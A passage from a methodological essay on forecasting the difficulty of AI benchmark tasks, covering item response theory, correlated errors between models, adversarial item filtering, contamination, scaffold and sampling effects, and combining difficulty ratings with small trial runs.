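Such reversals are probably less common than fitted models imply. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, but AI benchmarks tend to have many items and few models, so some items seem highly discriminating by chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to two benchmarks that check whether models respond safely to harmful requests. It found real differences in discrimination between items, but its first estimates greatly exaggerated them. When the researchers split the data at random, the 25 items that seemed most discriminating kept only 28% of their discrimination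 on one benchmark and 38% on the other. Those items kept 68% and 76% after the researchers changed the fitting method to pull extreme estimates towards typical values.

The difficulty ranking of items can also change for reasons unrelated to models' overall ability. Exam boards check for differential item functioning between groups of candidates, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests looking for it between groups of models with different architectures or training data. Translating a test can also change the ranking. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used the two-parameter model to compare the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. The rank correlations between languages averaged only 0.48 for a set of maths problems and 0.47 for MMLU, a large set of knowledge questions. Estimation errors and translation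 problems may partly explain these low correlations, but a designer who translates a benchmark can't assume that the hardest items will stay the hardest.

### Why twenty models may be worth two

The small-sample formula for pretests assumes that test-takers are independent draws from the target population. Models' mistakes are too similar to meet this assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random choices. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

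Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and they adjusted for chance agreement, since two unrelated models that each score 90% will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

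Models also vary less than people on questions with no wrong answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name examples of everyday categories. Orange was the first fruit that came to mind for 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers.

Statisticians describe the cost of such similarity with an effective sample size. If the errors of n models all correlate with one another at ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of this many independent models:

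effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, 20 models provide as much information as 20/8.6, or about 2.3, independent ones. For an item with a true pass rate of 50%, this raises the standard error of the observed rate from 0.11 to 0.33. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

A correlation of 0.4 between models' errors is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. The comparable figure for people was 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When Kohli shuffled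 each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the correlation fell to 0.06. Human disagreement therefore did little to identify the items on which the models failed together.

Other tasks have produced even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study cites earlier work for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Thirty answers with that correlation are worth 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model were typically worth only about 1.1, because they varied independently around the model's own average for the item, and repetition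 gave a precise estimate of that average but little information about how wrong it was.

These figures describe how well models' answers reveal the truth, but the designer wants to know which items are hard for models in general. That shared difficulty is one reason models fail together, and it makes even independent test-takers' results correlate. In the earlier pretest example, where true pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.3, any two test-takers' results would correlate at 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.36.

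The formula applies to difficulty only if ρ measures the errors that the trial models share with one another but not with the models of interest. Suppose 20 current models all fail a task because none has learned a certain file format. The 20 failures are a good forecast if next year's models haven't learned it either, but otherwise they amount to little more than one observation. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing trial models from different companies, but the shared mistakes of the strongest models limit how much that helps.

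### Keeping only the items that models fail

Some designers make a benchmark hard by rejecting any item that current models can solve. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Contributors tried each question on several frontier models before submitting it. A question with a short written answer went forward only if the models couldn't solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for expert reviewers, who chose the final set.

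In January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year, which was only slightly too early. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives the record as 48.4% on 12 February 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

This rise is compatible with a fixed order of difficulty, since better models would score higher even if every question kept its rank. But the original scores were a poor guide to how hard the questions were. Phan and colleagues say the scores were low "partially by design", because of the filter.

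This kind of filter makes items look harder than they are, partly because models fail some of them by chance. Suppose half of a designer's drafts have a true pass rate of 10% and the other half 50%. The designer makes five independent attempts at each draft and keeps those that fail every time, which are 59% of the harder drafts and 3% of the easier ones. The kept drafts have an observed pass rate of zero, but their true average is 12%. Phan and colleagues likewise attribute the low but non-zero scores on their finished benchmark to randomness in the models' answers.

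The filter also selects for the particular weaknesses of the models that the designer used. Imagine two models that each solve a share s of the drafts and always give the same result on the same draft. If the designer keeps only the drafts that the first model fails, that model will score zero. The second model's score will be:

score after filtering = s × (1 − φ)

Here φ is the correlation between the two models' failures across all the drafts. If s = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, the second model will score 30%, although it is no more capable than the first. The second model will score zero, like the first, only if both fail exactly the same drafts (φ = 1). A later model can therefore beat the filter models' scores partly because it fails different items.

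Filtering items with one model can also distort comparisons between models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, then tested other models on the rest. When the filter model was stronger, all the tested models scored lower. On two sets of sentence-pair questions, their ranking also appeared to change greatly. This may be partly because the scores fell between about 35% and 45%, close enough together that a few more correct answers can move a model several places.

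A filter based on failure also lets faulty items through, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that required several steps of reasoning, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. Such a high share could arise from a much lower rate of mistakes by contributors. About 19% of attempts produced a question that went to reviewers. If 3% of attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 16% of the questions reviewers received. Reviewers would catch some of them, but any they missed would look like the hardest questions on the benchmark, and better models would do no better on them.

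Designers who filter items this way can estimate difficulty more fairly by rerunning the surviving items, preferably on models that were not used to select them.

### Training and leaks change some items more than others

Training an AI model on similar tasks is like changing a curriculum, and leaking benchmark items is like leaking exam questions. Both can make some items much easier while leaving others almost unchanged.

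Companies' training priorities may affect which tasks are hard for their models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predicted each model's benchmark scores from one number for its general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimising for different things. If a company starts training heavily on a new kind of task, tasks of that kind may move from the hard end of a benchmark to the easy end within one generation of models.

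New generations can even do worse on some tests. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks, making 40 comparisons in all. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, while random variation alone would produce about 2, and 47.5% of the changes were declines. Developers may trade trustworthiness off against other qualities, so declines are probably less common on tests of pure ability. Still, a designer would be wrong to assume that every item on benchmarks like these gets easier with each generation.

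Leaks are a more direct cause of drift, because a model can reproduce an answer without being able to solve the problem. Suppose an item has b = 2 under the Rasch model, and all the models in a trial have θ = 1. Their pass rate should be 27%, lower than the 38% they would get on an item with b = 1.5. If 30% of the models have memorised the first item's answer and get it right 95% of the time, its pass rate rises to 47%. The first item now looks easier than the second, though it is still harder for every model that hasn't memorised its answer.

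Leaks can also mislead designers who choose between whole benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated a leak by raising the scores of a random 10% or 30% of models on one benchmark. Some selection methods avoided that benchmark, but a method that favors benchmarks whose scores can't be predicted from the others became more likely to choose it. In the strongest test on MMLU's subjects, the leaked subject rose from 57th place to a median of 10th. The simulation added the same amount to each affected model's score and didn't represent leaks of individual questions, which would probably raise scores less evenly.

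Unpublished items can help detect leaks, since leaks only affect items that models could have seen. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions for this purpose. If a new model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned something specific to the public set.

### What carries over from older models

The best reason to trust old difficulties is that one dimension of ability explains much of the data. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of items. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. Krsteski and Meyer used the Rasch model and found that a single scale can also describe individual tasks well. Both studies measured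 fit to results already used in the fitting, so they don't show how well old difficulties predict new models' results. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate ability scale for each of their six benchmarks worked better than one scale for all of them.

A common scale can connect generations of models that never took the same tests, as long as some models link them. Exam boards link tests with anchor items, but benchmark designers can also use shared test-takers. An old open-weight model will have the same abilities next year, so a designer can run it on new items and use its known ability to put them on the old scale. The designer would use many such models, because relying on a single model that had trained on tasks like the old items but not the new ones would shift all the estimates.

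Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of old difficulty estimates on newer models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They estimated the properties of science questions from the results of 2,998 models released before May 2024. They then used these estimates to choose a short test for each of 322 later models and predict its score on the full set. The predictions were off by about 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 when they split the models at random instead of by date. Withholding the entire Mixtral family of models had almost the same effect.

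This is encouraging, but it tests the models' total scores rather than the items' order of difficulty. If one question had become easier than expected and another harder, the errors could cancel out in the total. *RIDE* (2025) compared the order before and after adding two weaker models to the 35 used to calibrate 2,000 maths items. It barely changed, with a rank correlation that rounded to 1.00. But the original 35 models were in both calibrations, so a near-perfect correlation was almost guaranteed. A stricter test would calibrate the same items separately on old and new models and compare the two orders, as Gorham and Reynolds did with NCLEX candidates from different years.

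Old results are least informative about the hardest items. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 computer security tasks, a Rasch model put 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest of 11 agents, which means it expected even that agent to fail them more than half the time. If no agent has solved a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

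## Elicitation changes which tasks are hard

A task's difficulty for the same model can change with elicitation, which is everything a tester does to draw out the model's best performance, including the prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning budget and number of attempts. Better elicitation usually raises scores. An old ranking of tasks by difficulty still holds if better elicitation makes every task easier to the same degree, but not if it raises scores on some much more than on others.

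### How far scores move

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several scaffolds on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent must rerun the code behind a research paper and report a result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a smaller test that changed only the scaffold's strategy setting on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published SWE-bench scores.

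| Source | Model | What changed | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadgir and colleagues | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Scaffold | 51% | 95% |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | Scaffold | 82% | 100% |
| Nadgir and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | Reasoning effort | 92% | 97% |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | GPT-4o | Scaffold setting | 40% | 67% |
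| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scaffold | 34% | 54% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | Scaffold | 73% | 78% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The gain from reasoning effort is two tasks out of 39, and GPT-4o's range is four tasks out of 15. But GPT-5.4 solved 37 CORE-Bench tasks in one scaffold and 20 in another, a gap far too large to be chance.

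*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that scaffolds did not matter less for more capable models, contrary to its own advance prediction and to what the SWE-bench scores might suggest. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on two levels of GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 percentage points on the harder level. That figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap on the same level was only 6 points. One of the scaffolds also had a different set of tools, so the gaps don't come purely from how the scaffolds organise the work.

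Training may reduce a model's dependence on its scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes performance as robust across scaffolds and attributes this to the variety of tools and formats in the training data. But a model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks.

### Shifts that leave the order intact

Ge and colleagues, whose trained predictor forecasts the difficulty of coding tasks, split an agent's ability into one number for its model and one for its scaffold:

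P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − b)))

By their estimates, moving a model from the scaffold SWE-agent to OpenHands CodeAct 2.1 adds about 1.25 logits to its ability. Its success rate would rise from 50% to 78% on one task, and from 20% to 47% on a harder one. A better scaffold never changes the order of tasks by difficulty in their statistical model, because it adds the same amount of ability on every task.

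The additive model predicts results for new combinations of model and scaffold almost as well as an IRT model fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted. Ge and colleagues tested it on agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in the training data, but never together. Its AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.949 and 0.935 for the IRT model.

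This is weaker evidence for a fixed order than it seems. The IRT model used for comparison also gives each task a single difficulty, so it can't represent any reordering either. And when tasks differ widely in difficulty, a forecast can score well without ranking similar tasks correctly. Predicting only each task's average success rate gave AUCs of 0.852 and 0.839.

The data also barely distinguish the additive model from the alternatives. Ge and colleagues tried eight formulas for combining the two numbers, such as taking the larger one or multiplying them, and seven had AUCs between 0.933 and 0.939 on SWE-bench Verified. All eight produce a single ability for each agent, so none of them lets the difficulty ranking of tasks differ between agents. Terminal-Bench had an average of only three scaffolds per model, which gives few chances to see the additive model fail. Ge and colleagues warn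 that the additive model may stop working as companies train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

One CORE-Bench result does not fit the additive model. The scaffold CORE-Agent was the best of three for Claude Opus 4.6 and the worst of three for GPT-5.4. If a scaffold added the same amount to every model, its rank would be the same for both. A scaffold can therefore suit one model better than another. This result does not show whether a scaffold can also suit one task better than another, and the order of tasks by difficulty depends on that.

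### When a scaffold helps only some tasks

Suppose an agent has an ability of 0 and faces two tasks with difficulties of 0 and 1. It solves the first 50% of the time and the second 27% of the time. The tester then gives the agent a web browser. The first task doesn't need one, but the second depends on a fact that is easy to look up, so the browser adds 2 to the agent's ability on that task alone. Its success rate on the second task rises to 73%, so that task is now easier for the agent than the first, which it still solves 50% of the time.

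In general, let g be the extra ability that a change in elicitation gives on a particular task. The originally harder task becomes the easier one if:

g(harder task) − g(easier task) > b(harder task) − b(easier task)

In the example, 2 − 0 is greater than 1 − 0. Tasks of similar difficulty therefore switch order easily, while a trivial task and a nearly impossible one rarely do.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) estimates the size of these uneven effects from 29,923 attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. Its statistical model extends the Rasch model with extra terms, including one for each task-scaffold pair and one for each task-model pair. Within a benchmark, the tasks' general difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.41 logits, compared with 1.03 for the task-scaffold effects and 0.88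 for the task-model effects.

These figures make it possible to calculate how closely task difficulties for one agent should match those for another. If the model stays the same and the scaffold changes, the two agents share the general difficulties and the effects specific to the model, but not those specific to the scaffold. The correlation is:

r = (2.41² + 0.88²) / (2.41² + 0.88² + 1.03²) = 0.86

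The table gives the same calculation for other changes. The last column assumes the designer has already removed the obviously easy and obviously hard tasks, so the general difficulties have a standard deviation of only 1.

| Change | All tasks | Narrower set |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same scaffold | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| New scaffold, same model | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Both new | 0.76 | 0.35 |

By this estimate, changing the scaffold alters the order of task difficulty slightly more than changing the model does. Hardy and colleagues put an 84% probability on the scaffold effects being larger. The true correlations are probably lower than those in the table, because the researchers could not separate chance from effects specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold. But on most of the benchmarks, the comparison was between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark, and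 two general-purpose scaffolds might agree more closely.

Lists of solved tasks also suggest that changing the scaffold changes the order of tasks by difficulty. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, but the five together solved 184, and only 52 were solved by all five. If scaffolds differed only in how much ability they added, and luck played no part, the best one would have solved every problem that the others solved. Luck may explain some of the 37 it missed, since a second run of the best scaffold would probably have solved a few new problems.

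The overlap was even smaller on CORE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 32 in OpenCode, but failed only one task in both. If each scaffold's seven failures had been random, they would have shared 1.3 tasks on average. Failing a task in one scaffold therefore did not predict failing it in the other. The numbers are small, though, and the model had reasoning switched on only in OpenCode.

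The logs of failed runs help explain the difference. Across the models that Nadgir and colleagues tested, all 20 failures in OpenCode came from running out of time, giving up or failing to install the necessary software. In CORE-Agent, 14 of the 26 failures came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity, and another five came from resorting to reading a chart by eye or searching the web. A task whose software is hard to install may therefore be among the hardest in OpenCode, while a task with several similar-looking results may be among the hardest in CORE-Agent.

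It can be hard to predict which tasks a scaffold will help. Starace predicted that a scaffold that writes a full plan before acting would do best on tasks that involve reading files, where the order of steps matters, but the results contradicted this. It is easier to predict the effect of a tool that a task requires, such as a browser for a question about today's news.

### Repeated attempts can reorder tasks too

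Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a single model, allowing repeated attempts doesn't change the order of tasks by difficulty, because a task with a higher p also has a higher chance of at least one success. But a designer usually wants to know how hard tasks are for a range of models, and repeated attempts can change the order when success rates are averaged over several models.

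Suppose half of the models always solve task A and the other half never do, while every model solves task B 40% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% |

Allowing more attempts can change which of two tasks is harder. Suppose each model either always passes or always fails task A, while every model passes task B some of the time. Task A can be easier than B on one attempt but much harder on five, because extra attempts don't help a model that always fails A, but they turn most failures on B into passes. Tasks like A are common. On METR's software tasks, a model usually passes every run or fails every run.

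The rule for combining attempts can also change which tasks are harder, even for a single model. Under majority voting, the model answers a question several times and submits its most frequent answer. Suppose it answers question C correctly 40% of the time, with its wrong answers scattered over many possibilities. It answers question D correctly 45% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 55%. D is slightly easier on a single attempt, but with enough votes the model will almost always get C right and D wrong.

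### Reasoning effort and a model's own forecast

A model's internal state might help predict how hard a question is for that model under its particular settings. To test this, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, read the state after a model had processed a question but before it began to answer. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the thousands of numbers in that state, to predict how hard the question is for people and how often the model would answer it correctly.

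They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a maths competition for secondary-school students. IRT difficulties based on students' results were already available. To measure the models' own success rates, the researchers ran two small Qwen models 50 times on each problem and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, five times. They trained the probes on 640 problems and used another 160 to choose which part of the internal state to read. On the remaining 2,975 problems, the probes' predictions had these rank correlations with the true values:

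| Model | Human difficulty | Model's own success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The models' internal states contained more information about what students find hard than about what the models themselves would get wrong. Some of this information was visible in the problems' wording, since predictions based only on which words a problem used correlated with human difficulty at 0.72 to 0.74 and with the models' success at 0.25 to 0.47.

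GPT-OSS-20B's success became harder to predict as its reasoning effort rose, but this may be partly due to how predictability was measured. With more reasoning, the model solves more problems on all five attempts. Those problems tie at the top score, which lowers the rank correlation of even a perfect forecast.

The researchers also used AUC, which becomes less precise when failures are scarce but does not automatically fall. On three other sets of maths problems, they predicted whether the majority answer from five attempts would be correct. Average accuracy rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the probes' AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. But one set had only 30 problems, and the model failed two of them at high effort, so a third of the high-effort average depends on two failures. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the AUC at high effort to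 0.76, which suggests that much of the information was still present but that a weighted sum could not extract it. On programming problems, the AUC changed little with effort (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69).

There is also some evidence that reasoning helps unevenly. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose, the correlation between the probes' predictions of its success and human difficulty fell in size from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, including many that it could solve reliably. If extra reasoning had made every problem easier to the same degree, the correlation should have changed little. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the probes' predictions rather than the model's results. Kelly and colleagues found a more direct example with their benchmark of questions that are easy for people, where extra reasoning helped much less with images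 than with text.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning effort, based on predicted success and cost. On one set of maths problems, this matched the accuracy of the best combination at about 70% lower cost.

A designer could apply a probe to draft tasks without generating any answers. But the probe requires access to the model's internal state, which companies rarely give for closed models, and past results from the same model at the same reasoning effort. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code or long agent tasks.

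### Agents can keep their ranks while tasks change places

To test agents on fewer tasks, Ndzomga predicted each agent's full score from a subset of tasks, using a method that learned from earlier agents. When he left out one agent at a time, the best predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). When he left out every agent that used a particular scaffold, so that the scaffold was new to the method, R² fell to 0.65. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of agents fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. On one set of web-browsing tasks, the score predictions were worse than guessing the average every time, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

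These rankings are of agents, and they can hold even when the ranking of tasks changes. If a new scaffold swapped the difficulties of two tasks for every agent, the tasks would change order, but each agent's expected total score would stay the same, and so would the ranking of agents. The test also covered few scaffolds, since seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks had only two each.

A stable ranking of agents, meaning fixed pairs of model and scaffold, doesn't imply a stable ranking of models. Hardy and colleagues, whose data overlap with Ndzomga's, calculated reliability on a scale where 1 is a perfectly repeatable ranking. Across nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for agents but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Adding more tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most about 0.10, because it wouldn't provide data on how models perform in untested scaffolds.

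### The conditions a forecast has to name

A forecast of a task's failure rate has to specify the model and also the reasoning effort, the scaffold and tools, any limits on time or tokens, the number of attempts, and the rule for combining their results.

Even the time limit can decide the result. On one CORE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code found the cause of a crash, fixed it and calculated the right answer, but the 45-minute limit expired before the test collected the answer. The run counted as a failure but would have succeeded with a slightly longer limit.

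The simplest solution is to choose one set-up for the benchmark and forecast failure rates for that set-up. Designers who let entrants use any scaffold, as Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard does, can forecast only a task's general difficulty. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even a perfect forecast of general difficulty would correlate at about 0.87 with the difficulties for one particular agent, and at only 0.59 on the narrower set of tasks.

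## Combining ratings with a small trial run

A designer who can do a few trial runs can combine the results with ratings. The ratings give a starting estimate of each task's difficulty, called a prior, which the results then correct. A moderately accurate rating helps noticeably when there is only one attempt per task, but adds almost nothing after five independent attempts.

### Weighing a prediction against results

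Mislevy (1987), in *Exploiting Auxiliary Information about Items in the Estimation of Rasch Item Difficulty*, shows how to combine the two. Let s be the standard error of the difficulty estimated from results, and t the typical error of the predicted difficulty. The combined estimate is:

b(combined) = (b(results)/s² + b(predicted)/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

The precisions of the two estimates are 1/s² and 1/t². The combined estimate weights each one in proportion to its precision, and its own precision is the sum of the two precisions.

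Mislevy combined predicted difficulty with students' results for 20 fraction questions that 150 sixth-grade students had answered. He based the predictions on features of the questions, such as whether students had to find a common denominator. For one subtraction question, the predicted difficulty was −2.08 with a typical error of 0.58, and the estimate from students' answers was −1.05 with a standard error of 0.18. The estimate from the answers was more precise and got about ten times as much weight, so the combined estimate was −1.14. With only 15 students, the two would have had about equal weight, and the combined estimate would have been about −1.56.

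Over the whole test, the predictions added as much precision as testing about 40 more students. This estimate is probably too high, because Mislevy estimated the effects of six features from the same 20 questions.

### What a rating adds to each attempt

The same method works with correlations. If an estimate correlates at r with the true pass rates, its information is:

information = r² / (1 − r²)

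This is the variance of the true pass rates divided by the variance of the estimate's errors. If the errors in the ratings are unrelated to the errors in the runs, the designer can add the two amounts of information and convert the total, I, back into a correlation:

r = √(I / (1 + I))

When pass rates vary widely, one attempt per task gives a correlation of 0.60, according to the small-sample formula for pretests. The information in that attempt, r²/(1 − r²), is 0.36/0.64, or 0.563. A rating with a correlation of 0.40 provides 0.16/0.84, or 0.190, about a third as much as one attempt. Adding the two gives 0.753, which corresponds to a combined correlation of 0.66.

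| Attempts per task | Runs alone | With a rating of r = 0.40 | With a rating of r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Krsteski and Meyer's trained predictor reached a correlation of 0.40 on new tasks from known benchmarks, but only 0.225 on unseen benchmarks. At 0.225, the predictor adds about as much information as a tenth of an attempt, and combining it with a trial run would raise the trial run's correlation from 0.60 to 0.62.

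A designer can keep improving a difficulty estimate by adding runs, as far as the budget allows, but the information in a prediction is limited by how closely it follows actual difficulty. *How to Equate Tests with Little or No Data* (Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky, 1992) makes this point about exams, and treats even a fairly strong prediction as equivalent to a small or moderate sample of test-takers.

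AI models make similar mistakes, so their runs provide less information than these figures suggest, and the rating is relatively more useful. If five models each attempt every task once and their errors correlate at 0.4, the effective sample size is only 1.9. The runs alone then give a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.86, and adding the rating raises it to 0.75. Even with unlimited models of this kind, the correlation would reach only 0.76, or 0.78 with the rating.

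An LLM rater may add less than this, because it may overlook the same difficulties as the models in the trial. A human rater with the same correlation could then be more useful.

### Evidence from exams

In *Small Sample Estimation in Dichotomous Item Response Models*, Swaminathan, Hambleton and colleagues (2003) tested specialists' ratings of question difficulty as priors for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The ratings made difficulty estimates from small samples more accurate. Mislevy expected priors to help most in IRT models with several parameters per item, since small samples already give reasonable estimates in the Rasch model, which has only one.

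Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky used features coded by test developers to predict the properties of questions on a reading test for prospective teachers. The predictions accounted for 24% of the variation in difficulty, a correlation of 0.49. Combined with the answers of 250 people, they gave almost the same results as a calibration with about 5,000. The 250 people's answers probably explain most of that result, because predictions with a correlation of 0.49 provide only as much information as one or two test-takers' answers.

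They also scored people using the predictions alone. After allowing for prediction errors, they would have needed 58 questions to measure a typical person as precisely as 39 questions with known properties. Treating the predictions as exact made the test seem much more precise than it was. A designer should therefore record each prediction's uncertainty along with the prediction.

Priors from language models seem to follow the same pattern. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) used models to derive priors from the wording of survey questions, then estimated how strongly each question was related to the trait it measured. The priors reduced the average error, but by less as the number of respondents grew. According to the study, the prior may still introduce bias even when the average error falls. Ge and colleagues saw a similar decline when predicting a new agent's ability from its model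 and scaffold. The prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks, but its advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

### A procedure for 200 draft tasks

A designer with 200 drafts could combine ratings and runs as follows:

1. Fix the models and conditions that the forecast is about.
2. Mix in about ten anchor tasks with known results under similar conditions. These help convert judgements into pass rates and give an early check on the raters. Winsteps' *Anchored estimation*, a guide to Rasch software, expects some of ten anchors to misbehave and advises releasing any whose difficulty has changed.
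3. Ask several models from different companies which of two tasks is harder, and combine the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. Ten comparisons per task, each in both orders, should be enough.
4. Publish the predicted order before running anything, so that nobody can pick the prompt or rater that happens to fit the results. For secret tasks, a list of task numbers is enough.
5. Divide the predicted order into ten groups of 20 and choose four tasks at random from each group. Have five different models attempt each of these 40 tasks once. This would cost about as much as one attempt at all 200 drafts by one model.
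6. Update the estimates for the 40 tasks. Use their results to correct the predictions for the other 160, and run more tasks if the predictions turn out to be poor.
7. Report the rank correlation between the published order and the results within this benchmark, rather than an AUC.

To update the pass rate of a task that models have attempted, the designer can use this formula:

updated pass rate = (k × predicted pass rate + successes) / (k + attempts)

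Here k is the number of attempts the prediction counts for. It equals E / (V(1 − r²)), where V is the variance of the true pass rates and E is the average of p(1 − p), as in the small-sample formula. With the earlier values of V = 0.09, E = 0.16 and r = 0.40, k is 2.1. Without a rating, k would still be about 1.8, because extreme results from a few attempts are partly luck and the estimate should move towards the average. The rating adds about 0.3.

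Suppose all five attempts at each of two tasks fail, and the tasks' predicted pass rates were 40% and 60%. The updated rates are 12% and 18%, whereas the runs alone would have given both tasks the same rate.

Forty tasks are too few to measure the raters' accuracy precisely. If the true correlation is 0.40, random variation in the five attempts would lower the observed correlation to about 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.59. The trial could identify excellent ratings, but it might not distinguish mediocre ones from useless ones.

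### Which decisions can rely on weak predictions

Weak predictions are good enough for choosing tasks that cover a range of difficulty. Wang and colleagues note that exam boards often pretest new items without any prior idea of their difficulty, which makes it harder to fill gaps at particular levels. Picking tasks from every part of the predicted order will probably give a better spread than picking at random, and if the ratings are worthless, it is equivalent to picking at random.

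Weak predictions can also help a designer decide which tasks to try first. Suppose the designer wants the 50 hardest of the 200 drafts and starts with the 50 that the raters ranked hardest. If difficulties and ratings both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.40, this batch will contain about 21 of the 50 hardest tasks, compared with 12 or 13 in a random batch. Brant and colleagues similarly recommend using language models as cheap screeners for exam questions, after correcting for the models' general bias.

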